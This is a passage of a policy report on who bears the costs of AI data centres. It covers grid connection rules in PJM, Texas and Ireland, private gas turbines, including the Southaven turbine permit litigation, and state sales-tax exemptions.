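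A site can also slow down instead of stopping. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, the start-up Emerald AI reduced the power use of a cluster of 256 chips by 25% for three hours on a day of high demand, mainly by slowing or pausing jobs that could wait. The trial is evidence that the software works, but a 500 MW site has hundreds of thousands of chips, and a large training run needs them to stay synchronised.

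Answering users' requests is harder to postpone. A company can send the requests to another region only if it has spare chips there, and labs that are rationing their services have few. At a leased site, the landlord is the utility's customer and has to accept the utility's right to cut the power, but it may have promised the lab that the computing would always be available. Unless the lease passes that risk to the lab, the landlord has to pay for backup power or compensate the lab.

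Most data centres have backup generators, so they can already run without the grid for a time. In January 2026, the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) order allowed PJM to call on those generators for a few days as a last resort before cutting off other customers.

However, data centres can do harm by disconnecting without warning. A cut in their demand helps the grid only if the operator controls when it happens and how fast. On 22 July 2026, nearly 3.9 GW of data centres in PJM's region switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance on the transmission network. PJM (2026) calls it the largest such event in its history. Power plants were suddenly producing more electricity than customers were using, which affected voltage and frequency far beyond Virginia. PJM has proposed rules that would keep data centres connected through such disturbances.

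### The federal dispute, October 2025 to November 2026

In October 2025, the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, told FERC to consider a standard national procedure for connecting large customers to the transmission network. His proposal would have made these customers pay the full cost of the network upgrades assigned to them. Customers that agreed to be cut off, or to run their own generators, would get a study within 60 days, according to Enchanted Rock's *FERC Order Unlocks New Rules for AI-Driven Demand*. Those needing firm service would wait longer. Wright also wanted operators to study data centres and power plants together, because building them near each other can reduce the upgrades both need.

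In its comments, PJM (2025) warned that a central process for large customers would bring its own costs and delays, which were likely to undermine the aim of connecting them quickly. It also worried about the effect on the queue for power plants.

FERC dealt with sites beside power plants in a separate order that December. On 18 June 2026 it addressed other large customers by sending orders to six regional grid operators instead of writing one national rule. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the version addressed to PJM, found that PJM's rules appeared unjust and told it to defend them or explain how it would fix them. FERC suggested covering new customers of 50 MW or more that connect above 69 kilovolts.

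FERC asked for more openness about upgrade costs and a standard agreement for recovering them from the customer who needs the upgrades. The payments would count towards what the transmission owner is allowed to collect, so other customers wouldn't pay for the same equipment. To address the wait for connections, FERC wanted clear study procedures and services for customers willing to limit their use. It also told PJM to avoid disrupting existing contracts, so the new terms would mainly affect later customers. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

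Under PJM's July plan for the emergency purchase, areas with more forecast growth would pay more, and local utilities were supposed to pass the cost on to data centres. If a utility didn't, every customer in the area would pay, including households. On 29 September, FERC accepted the plan but suspended it for five months and opened a hearing on how to divide the cost, what a transmission owner owes if it leaves PJM, and how much collateral the buyers must post (Duwve, 2026).

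FERC's chair called PJM's handling of the problem a "mess" (Howland, 2026). PJM (2026) filed an amended proposal on 29 October. It would base the charges on firm growth in large customers' demand between the summer of 2026 and 2028/29, and collect them from the suppliers that serve those customers. Whether the data centres pay still depends on the suppliers' rates. The purchase would begin on 1 March 2027 instead of 30 September 2026. The chosen plants may start as late as June 2032, so the region could fall short of its reserve target for several years.

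PJM had meanwhile asked FERC to approve its plan to let large customers connect without bringing new supply. PJM would cut these customers off before others when a shortage threatened. They would therefore either pay for new power plants or lose computing time when they were cut off, and households would be less likely to suffer power cuts.

FERC rejected most of this plan on 9 October. It found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). In June, FERC had asked for services for customers that were "willing and able" to limit their use, but PJM wanted to impose interruptions on customers who hadn't volunteered. The decision left data centres with no federal duty to bring supply or accept power cuts before other customers, who were left sharing the risk of a shortage.

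On 16 November, PJM proposed Fast Energization, under which it would study power plants and large customers together, ask for money and proof of readiness earlier, and cut the projected time from two years to one (PJM, 2026). Developers that couldn't pay early would lose their places, and the rest would wait up to a year for the study and then for construction. Five grid operators filed plans with FERC for connecting large loads (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). The other operators concentrated on flexible demand, rules for bringing new supply, and openness about costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

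John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large buyers of electricity, argues that PJM's combined "mega queue" would slow down both new power plants and new customers (Miller, 2026, *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*). The association's members have an interest in quick connections, but PJM itself had made a similar argument a year earlier. A year-long study would also take longer than the 45 to 60 days AEP Ohio aims for, if customers who need no regional upgrades still had to go through it. The design would help where a data centre and a nearby plant can share upgrades. FERC has not yet ruled on the filings.

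### Texas and Ireland

Texas can do what PJM could not, because most of its grid lies outside FERC's authority and the state regulates both the grid operator and the utilities' wires. In 2025 its legislature passed Senate Bill 6, which applies mainly to customers of 75 MW or more. An applicant must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, prove that it controls the site and show a financial commitment. It must also disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to delay or withdraw this one. The disclosure rule addresses duplicate requests only within Texas, so a developer can still apply in another state, such as Ohio.

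The law also requires utilities to be able to disconnect large customers that connect after 2025, apart from some critical ones, when the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, orders power cuts to prevent a wider failure. ERCOT can also tell those with backup generators to run them or reduce demand shortly before it orders cuts. Data centres bear more of the burden in an emergency, but they don't have to bring new supply, so household bills can still rise in ordinary hours. The law requires the state's regulator to review by the end of 2026 how it divides transmission costs.

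Senate Bill 6 didn't immediately produce a believable forecast of electricity demand. In late 2025, before regulators had finished the law's detailed rules, ERCOT was tracking more than 200 GW of requests from large customers, more than twice Texas's record demand of about 85 GW.

Ireland has gone further, after years of scarce grid capacity around Dublin. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and the grid operator, EirGrid, had effectively stopped accepting new ones in the Dublin area. In December 2025, the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, adopted a policy that requires large new data centres to have generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can meet their full requested demand and are available to the electricity market. The data centres must also match 80% of their annual use with new Irish renewable power, and have about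 six years to reach that level.

An Irish data centre must therefore pay for its own supply as a condition of connecting, whereas PJM's plan would have made this one of two options. The Irish rule protects existing customers better than the Texas law does, but a data centre can still face a long wait where the wires are full. Ireland also has less choice because its peak demand is only about 6 GW. A single 500 MW site would add a twelfth to that, and a forecast that counted the same site five times would add nearly half.

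## Power plants built for the data centre

A developer that doesn't want to wait for the grid can build its own power plant. By October 2026, developers had announced more than 100 gas plants at American data centres, totalling over 115 GW, more than double California's peak demand, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Only 4.9 GW was running, and another 15.8 GW was under construction. Supporters say that a data centre with its own supply pays its own way, but that depends partly on how the site, the plant and the grid are connected.

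### Four arrangements that divide costs differently

| Arrangement | Who pays for generation | Who provides backup | Who pays for transmission | Costs that can remain with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site with no grid connection | Data centre | Data centre, with spare units or batteries | Nobody, as it uses none | Exhaust, noise, higher prices for gas and turbines |
| Own plant with grid backup | Data centre | Grid | Data centre, but only for the demand the tariff counts | The same, plus plants and lines kept ready for it |
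| Site beside an existing power station | Data centre, through a contract with the station's owner | Grid | Data centre, but only for the demand the tariff counts | Replacing the power the station used to sell to everyone |
| New supply delivered over the grid | Data centre, by contract | Grid | Data centre, at normal rates | Shortages until the new plant opens |

An off-grid site has to keep running through every breakdown without outside power, so its owner buys more generators than the site normally runs. A site with grid backup can manage with fewer. Abilene, for example, has both a grid connection and on-site turbines.

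The best-known site planned beside an existing power station is the campus Amazon bought in 2024 next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Amazon intended to take up to 960 MW directly from the plant, but FERC rejected an agreement that would have increased the direct supply from 300 to 480 MW. In 2025 Amazon and the plant's owner, Talen, switched to a larger contract under which the power travels over the grid and is subject to the same transmission charges other customers pay.

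Microsoft's contract at Mount Pleasant and Meta's at Hyperion are for new supply delivered over the grid. This arrangement usually leaves other customers with the fewest costs, provided the new plant opens on time and runs when the data centre needs it. For example, a solar farm can generate as much electricity in a year as a site uses, but the grid still has to supply the site every night.

### The cost of standing ready

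Suppose a 500 MW site has a gas plant that supplies it for 99% of the year. For the other 88 hours the plant is down, and the site draws 500 MW from the grid. It buys about 44,000 MWh a year, which costs about $3 million at $70 per MWh.

To cover those hours, the region needs 500 MW of power plants and enough transmission lines to deliver their output. At PJM's latest capacity price of $325 per MW-day, the plants cost $59 million a year. If transmission costs $60,000 per MW a year, the lines cost another $30 million. Keeping this capacity on standby for the site costs up to $89 million a year, about thirty times what the site pays for energy. If the site's tariff charges only for energy, other customers pay the $89 million.

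That figure is an upper limit. A plant with twenty 25 MW units rarely loses them all at once, and breakdowns at different sites seldom coincide, so the grid can hold a smaller reserve that all the sites share. But if a gas pipeline fails in a cold spell, every unit can stop just when the grid is also short of power. Most of the standby cost disappears only if the site can't draw power from the grid at such times.

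### FERC's new services in PJM

PJM's old rules let a site with its own plant avoid much of this cost by subtracting all of the plant's output from the demand that counted towards transmission charges. If the plant was running when PJM measured demand, the 500 MW site's demand counted as zero.

In December 2025, FERC found this rule unreasonable. It also found that PJM had no clear terms for data centres connected on a power station's side of the meter, and ordered PJM to offer three new services. FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) upheld most of that decision in June and set some of the prices. It also opened the new services to other sites that have their own generation and can limit what they take from the grid.

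National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) describes the services. Interim service, the non-firm stopgap mentioned earlier, becomes ordinary firm service once the network upgrades are ready. Firm contract demand guarantees the site a fixed amount of power, which can be much less than its full demand. Non-firm contract demand also covers a fixed amount, but PJM can withdraw it when the network is short.

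The table applies the rules to the 500 MW site at the same assumed transmission price.

| Service | What the site may draw | Transmission charge per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firm service, old rule | 500 MW | $0 if its plant runs at the peak |
| Ordinary firm service, new rule | 500 MW | $27 million |
| Firm contract demand, 100 MW | 100 MW | $6 million |
| Non-firm contract demand, 100 MW | 100 MW when available | Less than $6 million |
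| Non-firm contract demand, 0 MW | Nothing | $0 |

The second row comes to $27 million because a site may now subtract only 50 MW of its demand. With 100 MW of firm contract demand, the site would also owe about $12 million for capacity at the latest auction price. Customers on either contract-demand service help pay to keep the grid's frequency steady and to restart the grid after a blackout, in proportion to their full 500 MW demand.

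A site that promises to limit its demand has to install equipment that enforces the limit. If it draws more than it reserved, it pays a penalty at twice the firm rate, and it loses its service if it fails to obey PJM's instructions a second time. A site also can't move from firm to non-firm contract demand for five years, which stops it from dropping its share of capacity costs whenever prices rise.

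The last row of the table is the most contentious. A site that reserves no power from the grid can stay connected and use the grid to steady its plant's output, and FERC found too little evidence to justify an extra charge for this. Commissioner Judy Chang agreed to wait for experience with such sites but warned that they could shift costs to other customers, according to the Troutman Energy Report. The National Law Review also mentions the option of disconnecting the power station from PJM and using it to supply the data centre off the grid.

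These rules will take time to have an effect. PJM proposed to start the new services in June 2029, but FERC urged it to consider an earlier date. Plants with a contract in place by 18 December 2025 keep the old subtraction rule, and the discount it gives them, until the contract ends.

### Choosing the equipment

Most developers choose gas because gas plants can run day and night. A simple-cycle turbine burns gas to turn a generator and lets the hot exhaust escape. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. It produces roughly 45% more electricity from the same fuel but takes longer to build. Newsroom America reports that few of the planned plants will use combined-cycle turbines.

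Turbines are also hard to get. GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, expected to end 2025 with 80 GW of orders and reservations stretching into 2029. Some developers therefore use smaller machines that arrive sooner. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) describes generators mounted on lorries and turbines designed for aircraft and warships. Novva's site in West Jordan, Utah, uses gas engines that each produce only a few megawatts, so it loses little power when one breaks down.

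Fuel cells produce electricity from gas without burning it, which avoids most of the pollution that causes smog. In 2025 the manufacturer Bloom Energy said it could power an entire Oracle data centre within 90 days. In January 2026, AEP Ohio's parent company agreed to pay Bloom $2.65 billion for most of a 900 MW option, which implies a price of at least $2,900 per kilowatt.

Batteries can absorb the sudden swings in demand that AI training causes, but they need another power source to charge them. At BloombergNEF's 2025 world average of $117 per kilowatt-hour, enough batteries to supply a gigawatt for four hours would cost about $470 million. Nuclear power is the slowest choice. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion for 2.2 GW, or $16,000 per kilowatt, and opened seven years late. Restarting a closed reactor is quicker, and Microsoft has a contract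 to buy the output of a Three Mile Island reactor that was due to restart in 2027.

A private gas plant can be worth building even if its power costs more than the grid's. Suppose the owner of the earlier one-gigawatt site builds 1.3 GW of turbines, to allow for breakdowns, at $3,000 per kilowatt, the top of the range that Lahvis and colleagues cite. Over 15 years at 7% interest, the plant costs about $54 for each MWh the site uses. Fuel for simple-cycle turbines adds $38 if gas costs $4 per million British thermal units (Btu). The total is $92 per MWh before maintenance, compared with $70 from the grid, so the site pays about $175 million more a year. If the plant lets the site open twelve months sooner, the owner saves $840 million in interest on empty buildings alone, which covers nearly five years of the extra cost.

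Counts of planned capacity vary with what researchers include. BloombergNEF has tracked 165 GW of gas plants proposed alongside American data centres, and 181 GW worldwide, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). Martos, in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, counts 378 GW of gas power in development in the United States for all purposes. Many of these plants will never open, but construction has also sped up. Thomas found that private capacity in operation nearly doubled between June and October 2026, while capacity under construction quadrupled.

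### How SpaceXAI got power in Memphis

SpaceXAI, which court papers still call xAI, has prioritised speed more than any other lab. In June 2024 it announced the Memphis site that became Colossus 1, and it began installing turbines soon afterwards. As of August, the county health department had no air permit on file for them. This account comes from *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the company's opponents in court.

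In January 2025, the company applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Aerial photographs in April showed 35, and thermal images showed more than 30 of them running, although the mayor had said that only 15 were running. After the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, threatened to sue in June, the company removed the turbines that lacked permits. The county approved the other 15 in July.

The company repeated the approach across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2. Its subsidiary MZX Tech bought a former power plant site on 16 July 2025, and the first three turbines were on site by 1 August. By 11 December, 18 turbines with a capacity of 400 MW were operational, according to emails from the company's consultants reproduced in the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026). The site had 27 turbines with a capacity of at least 495 MW by early January, and 57 turbines by June (Route Fifty's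 *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026)). Sites that wait for the grid typically take about two years to open their first phase.

### The permit dispute

Under the federal Clean Air Act, a plant that could emit 250 tons a year of a major pollutant needs a permit before construction, and the permit requires the best available pollution controls. The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Fourteen have, or were due to get, equipment that removes most of these gases from the exhaust. The other thirteen rely on water injection, which usually reduces emissions less.

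Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company in July 2025 that it needed no permit because the turbines sat on trailers and would each stay for less than a year. But under the federal emission standard, a turbine is stationary unless it moves while it works, even if it is mounted on a vehicle. According to SELC, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stated in January 2026 that even portable and temporary turbines need permits. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) includes images of the turbines still operating after that.

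In March the state approved a permit for 41 permanent turbines. DeSoto County News reported that the company planned to use the mobile turbines until the permanent plant was ready in early 2027. The NAACP is appealing the permit, and in April it also sued over the turbines that ran without a permit.

The federal government joined the lawsuit on xAI's side in June, although the EPA had backed the plaintiffs' reading of the law five months earlier. The Defense Department called the data centre critical to national security (DiGangi, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*, 2026). On 19 October Judge Debra Brown ruled that the government could take part in the case but could not end it on its own authority (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). Four days later the Justice Department asked the court to declare that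 the suit can't proceed over its objection (Bot Mutiny, *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines*, 2026). It had also asked an appeals court to pause the case (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting*, 2026).

On 30 October Brown refused to dismiss the lawsuit. She ruled that the turbines aren't exempt as mobile sources and that the state regulator's opinion doesn't bind the court, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). Her ruling leaves open what penalties the company owes and whether it must switch the turbines off.

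Fines alone would probably not have changed the company's decision. The maximum fine is $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court treated each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, fines could reach about $100 million a month, while leaving 500 MW of chips and buildings idle would cost about $300 million a month on the earlier assumptions. An order to stop the turbines would therefore cost far more than the fines, and SpaceX listed injunctions and revoked permits as a risk to its AI business in its IPO filing. In the same filing, SpaceX said it planned to buy $2.8 billion of turbines over three years, including $2 billion of mobile ones, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*.

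### What the neighbours bear

Earthjustice, another group that represents the NAACP, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the Southaven plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. A nurse living less than a mile away wears earplugs to sleep. Other residents have sued separately over noise and lower home values (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*). xAI and SpaceX argue that several of the suit's claims rest on flawed legal theories (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*).

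The harm to health is harder to measure than the noise. A study that SELC released modelled the planned plant and estimated that fine particles from more than 40 turbines would cause tens of millions of dollars of damage, but it didn't count actual illnesses. SELC also cites a study of satellite data that found 3% more nitrogen dioxide in the air after the company arrived in Memphis, though traffic and other industry could account for some of that. Ozone in the area already exceeded the federal limit, so the turbines added to an existing problem. Even if the computing is worth far more than the damage, the money goes to people other than those harmed.

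Memphis has agreed to spend a quarter of its tax revenue from the company on the neighbourhoods nearest the company's sites. Residents of Southaven, which is in another state, get nothing from this arrangement.

### Anthropic as a buyer of private power

Anthropic now depends on the same power plants. In May 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, according to the company filing quoted in *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (Manuel, 2026). Just over two months of these payments would cover the cost of all the turbines SpaceX plans to buy. The lawsuit names only xAI and MZX Tech, so Anthropic wouldn't owe the penalties, but an order to stop the turbines could interrupt computing it relies on. Either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice (Engadget, *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public*).

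Thomas reports that between June and October Anthropic went from an insignificant buyer of on-site gas power to one of the largest. A lab that rents a data centre can use on-site power without owning turbines or applying for permits, and the landlord handles relations with neighbours.

### Does private generation pay its own way?

Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, told the court that SpaceXAI's investment would keep other customers' electricity rates from rising, DeSoto County News reported. He has a point, because a site that generates its own power doesn't need a utility to build plants that might go unused, and doesn't compete for scarce power in the regional market. In Zhou and colleagues' model of Texas, gas plants beside the data centres removed nearly half the increase in household costs. But a data centre that doesn't raise electricity bills can still burden people in other ways.

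Private power plants add to demand for gas. If they run simple-cycle turbines at 80% of capacity, the 4.9 GW in operation uses less than 1% of American gas production. Adding the plants under construction would raise the share to 3% or 4%, and all 115 GW would use nearly a fifth. That much demand would probably raise heating bills and the price of electricity from every other gas plant. A data centre on the grid would often cause gas plants to run too, so private generation adds only the difference in gas use. The difference is still large where a simple-cycle turbine replaces a combined-cycle plant, or nuclear and renewable plants, which supply about 40% of American electricity.

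Developers of private plants also compete with utilities for turbines. If a developer outbids a utility, the utility's customers, including households, wait longer for new supply or pay more for it. Off-grid sites can make the shortage worse because each needs its own spare turbines, while customers on the grid share spare capacity. The effect is smaller for trailer-mounted units, which utilities seldom want for permanent plants. High prices should in time lead manufacturers to make more turbines, which would ease the shortage.

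Taking over an existing plant does the least to help other customers. If Amazon had drawn 960 MW directly from Susquehanna, PJM would have lost about as much supply as a new 960 MW data centre adds in demand. Either change would have increased PJM's latest shortfall from 6,831 MW to nearly 7,800 MW. Other customers would have had to pay to replace the power Amazon took.

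## Tax breaks, public land and public credit

Taxpayers can also bear part of a data centre's cost, even if it doesn't raise electricity bills. Most American states let large data centres buy chips and servers without paying sales tax, and many counties reduce the data centres' property tax. The federal government offers land, loans and faster tax deductions.

### What counts as a subsidy

A tax rule or public deal is a subsidy if it treats a data centre better than an ordinary business in the same position. Without that comparison, any tax a company doesn't owe would count as a subsidy.

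A federal law of July 2025 permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of computers from their taxable profits in the first year, instead of over six tax years. For $30 billion of equipment, the deduction saves $6.3 billion at the 21% corporate tax rate either way, but taking it all at once is worth about $700 million more at a 7% annual discount rate. Data-centre owners gain more than most companies because they buy so much equipment. But a haulage company can do the same with its lorries, so the rule isn't a subsidy specifically for data centres. It also does little for a lab that has no taxable profits yet.

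Sales tax exemptions are harder to classify as subsidies. *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* (Walczak, 2026), written for the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, argues that exempting data-centre equipment is ordinary tax treatment. Forty-six states either exempt factory machinery automatically or have no general sales tax. Servers are production equipment too, but only two states with a sales tax exempt them automatically for every data centre. Most others require a minimum investment or number of jobs. Walczak also points out that taxing equipment makes shoppers pay tax twice, because the price of their groceries already includes the tax on the shop's computing.

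But an accounting firm that buys the same server usually pays the tax, and Texas requires an investment of at least $200 million before it exempts a data centre. Factories get similar treatment, but compared with other buyers of computers, data centres get a subsidy that only large operators can claim. Walczak would prefer to exempt all data centres automatically, which would remove the advantage large ones have over small ones.

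### Who bears the cost of each kind of support

| Support | What the data centre gains | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| State sales-tax exemption | Cheaper equipment | State taxpayers, and local ones if the exemption covers local tax |
| Local property-tax abatement | A lower tax bill each year | The county's residents, schools and other property owners |
| Immediate federal deduction | Lower tax now, higher tax later | Federal taxpayers |
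| Federal land | A site with a single public landlord | Federal taxpayers, if the rent is below the market rate |
| Public loan or guarantee | Cheaper borrowing | Taxpayers, if the borrower can't repay |
| Purchase commitment | An assured customer | Taxpayers, if the government overpays or buys more than it needs |

Property-tax abatements are often partial. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) describes a typical complex near Atlanta, worth more than $2 billion, that would owe $33.6 million a year, of which local governments waive $5.9 million. Counties can therefore do well from data centres even when the state loses money on them. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres provide almost 45% of county revenue from 3% of the land, according to Walczak.

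Most of the federal support dates from 23 July 2025, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to start a programme of financial support for large data centres and the equipment that powers them. The support could include loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements. The order also told federal departments to offer land, and the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Land is a small part of the cost of a gigawatt campus, so developers would gain more from a quicker start than from cheap rent. Trump revoked an earlier order that had attached safety terms to such leases.

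A federal loan guarantee can cost taxpayers money even though the government pays nothing at first. For example, if a guarantee lowers the interest rate on a company's $10 billion loan from 9% to 5%, the company saves $400 million a year. If the company has a 5% chance of defaulting each year, and the government would recover half the money, taxpayers' expected loss is $250 million a year.

### What a 6% exemption is worth

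The computing hardware for a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs roughly $30 billion, by Epoch AI's general estimate. A 6% sales-tax exemption on that hardware saves the owner $1.8 billion. If the owner replaces the chips after five years at the same price, the exemption saves another $1.8 billion. Over a building's fifteen-year life, with two replacements, the exemption is worth about $4 billion in today's money.

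In the year to June 2025, data-centre operators in Virginia bought $33.2 billion of tax-exempt equipment and software and saved $1.9 billion in state and local tax, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). The operators reported these figures themselves, and nobody checked them independently.

Spread over the chips' five-year life, the $1.8 billion comes to about $440 million a year. That is 5% of the cost of running the one-gigawatt site described earlier, and nearly as much as the site's electricity bill. But leaving the site idle with its chips installed costs $600 million a month, so its owner would gain by giving up the whole exemption if that meant opening a little over three months sooner. The exemption matters most when a developer is choosing between two states that can supply power at about the same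 time.

### How the costs outgrew the forecasts

Several states approved their exemptions when data centres were much smaller, and badly underestimated what they would cost.

| State | Revenue forgone | Earlier forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $1.9 billion in fiscal 2025, state and local | $2.1 million for 2009 |
| Ohio | Nearly $1.6 billion in 2025 | $136 million for fiscal 2025 |
| Texas | At least $1.3 billion in 2026 | About $180 million for the 2027–28 budget period |
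| Georgia | $474 million in fiscal 2025, state only | – |
| Wisconsin | More than $2 billion in total | None |

The forecast for Virginia comes from The Commonwealth Institute, a think tank in the state, and the figures for Ohio come from Seattle DJC's *Ohio suspends tax break for data centers* (2026). *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026) reports that the Texas exemption never cost more than $30 million a year before 2023. The state now expects to forgo $3.2 billion over two years. Budget analysts in Wisconsin made no estimate of the exemption's cost when it passed in 2023, according to PBS Wisconsin. The Wisconsin exemption now covers Microsoft's campus at Mount Pleasant and the Oracle and OpenAI campus at Port Washington.

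The totals aren't directly comparable. Georgia's $474 million leaves out local tax and a second exemption for bulk purchases of computers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DATA SURGE* (2026) reports that the two programmes together cost more than $1 billion that year. At least 14 states don't disclose how much revenue they lose, according to a count by Good Jobs First, a group critical of corporate subsidies, cited in Fortune (2026). Illinois stopped publishing its yearly figure in fiscal 2023.

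States don't always check that companies meet the terms of their tax breaks. Texas has audited 20 of the 138 data centres that qualified for its sales tax exemption and found six that broke the terms (Cobler, 2026, *Texas’ multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing*). If those 20 are typical, about 40 of the 138 are claiming an exemption they haven't earned, though auditors may have started with the most doubtful ones.

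### What the states got for their money

Permanent jobs are a small part of the return. Virginia's data centre operators employed 9,395 people in fiscal 2025, so the exemption cost about $207,000 per employee that year. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's auditors, found that most of the economic benefit comes during construction.

*Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026) reports the same auditors' estimate that each dollar of forgone tax brought the state 48 cents in other revenue. Yet Cardinal News (2026) described the exemption as Virginia's second-best incentive, because the auditors found that it produced about $6 of labour income per dollar. The two findings can both be true because the state collects only a fraction of workers' wages in tax. At a 5% income tax, $6 of wages would bring in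 30 cents.

Georgia's tax exemption for data centres brought in $41.5 million of state tax in fiscal 2025, against $474.2 million forgone. The state therefore got back about 9 cents for each dollar forgone. State auditors had first reported a much better result, then corrected it to these figures, according to GPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster.

These results depend heavily on how many data centres would have been built without the exemption. Georgia's researchers credited the exemption with 30% of construction. In their 2022 study, they had assumed 90%, a figure borrowed from Virginia. At 90%, the same calculation would give 26 cents per dollar instead of 9.

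### More data centres, or the same ones elsewhere?

Justice and Shepherd (2025) explain in *Tax Incentive Evaluation* why Georgia's figure changed. In 2022 hardly anyone had used the exemption, so there was little to study. By 2025 they had tax records for 34 data centres and a commercial database of sites across the country. Using a statistical model that also accounted for exemptions in neighbouring states, they attributed 30% of Georgia's construction since 2022 to the tax break. They warn that no model can include everything that affects a company's choice, but their estimate is still better evidence than an assumption taken from another state.

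A 2018 study by the Upjohn Institute, an employment research centre, estimated that 75% to 98% of subsidised companies would have made the same choice without the subsidy, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026). The study covered many industries, but data centres buy far more equipment per building than most businesses, so sales tax probably affects their choices more.

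Whether Virginia's sales tax exemption raises or lowers public revenue depends on how much of the investment it caused. State and local governments there expect to collect $5.3 billion over about five years from the investments of fiscal 2024 and 2025, and they gave up $3.2 billion in sales tax. If all of that investment had come anyway, they could have collected $8.6 billion without the exemption. They come out ahead only if the exemption caused at least 38% of the investment. They gain about $4.5 billion at Virginia's assumed 90% and lose about $660 million at Georgia's 30%.

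The tax department reports a gain of only $1.3 billion at 90%, because it subtracts the forgone sales tax from the revenue Virginia collects. But its revenue forecast is generous, because it counts existing jobs as jobs the exemption saved. Local governments receive about two thirds of the expected revenue, so a county can gain from a data centre even if the state loses money on it.

All of these estimates measure whether a data centre came to one state, and none shows that the country gained an extra one. If Georgia's exemption attracts a campus that would otherwise have opened in Tennessee, Georgia gains but national computing capacity stays the same. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model suggests that national capacity would change little if every state withdrew its tax breaks, because losing them lowered a site's value by only about 3%. An operator with thin margins might cancel a project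 over that loss, but a frontier lab short of computing capacity probably wouldn't.

Tax breaks seem to affect where data centres are built, but the effect is hard to separate from other causes. Among the seven states with the most data centres, California is the only one that has long taxed their equipment in full. It has 11.7% of the group's existing sites but only 3.7% of those planned, according to Walczak, who acknowledges that tax is only one of the state's high costs. In Washington State, by contrast, an exemption for urban counties saved companies $42.4 million from 2023 to 2026, but they used it only to refurbish existing buildings. The Washington State Legislature's *2026 tax preference review* (2026) recommends letting the exemption expire because nobody used it to build a new data centre.

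### Why states compete, and how they began to stop

Justice and Shepherd explain that companies usually consider tax only after shortlisting sites with good power supplies. By then, several states can each offer what the company needs, so a tax break can determine which one it chooses. In 2009, when Apple seemed to prefer Virginia for a data centre, North Carolina passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million over three decades. Apple chose North Carolina, and Virginia then created its own exemption. A state that ends its tax break alone risks losing projects to its neighbours, even if all of them would be better off ending theirs together.

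In 2026 many states cut back their tax breaks for data centres. CBPP, a think tank that studies public budgets, counted bills to repeal or restrict them in at least 25 states. Eight states passed one, and Maine repealed all of its breaks. Arizona paused its exemption until June 2029, according to MultiState, which tracks state laws. The governors of Ohio, Illinois and Massachusetts paused theirs, and Thomson Reuters reports that Nebraska's governor cut data centres off from the state's main incentive programme.

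Most of these pauses affect new projects. Existing sites face a larger threat from a tax on replacement chips, because an owner who expected to save $1.8 billion every five years can't easily move the building. Hindustan Times' *States That Gave Data Centers Billions in Tax Breaks* (2026) reported in September that Amazon, Meta and Google could lose exemptions meant to last for decades. Walczak argues that breaking such agreements would make other industries wary of a state's promises. Washington State has already ended its exemption for replacement servers, and Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* reports that Governor Bob Ferguson wants to end what remains for new data centres. Cobler and Mahajan expect Texas's exemption to become the most expensive in the country, and Governor Greg Abbott wants lawmakers to repeal it in 2027.

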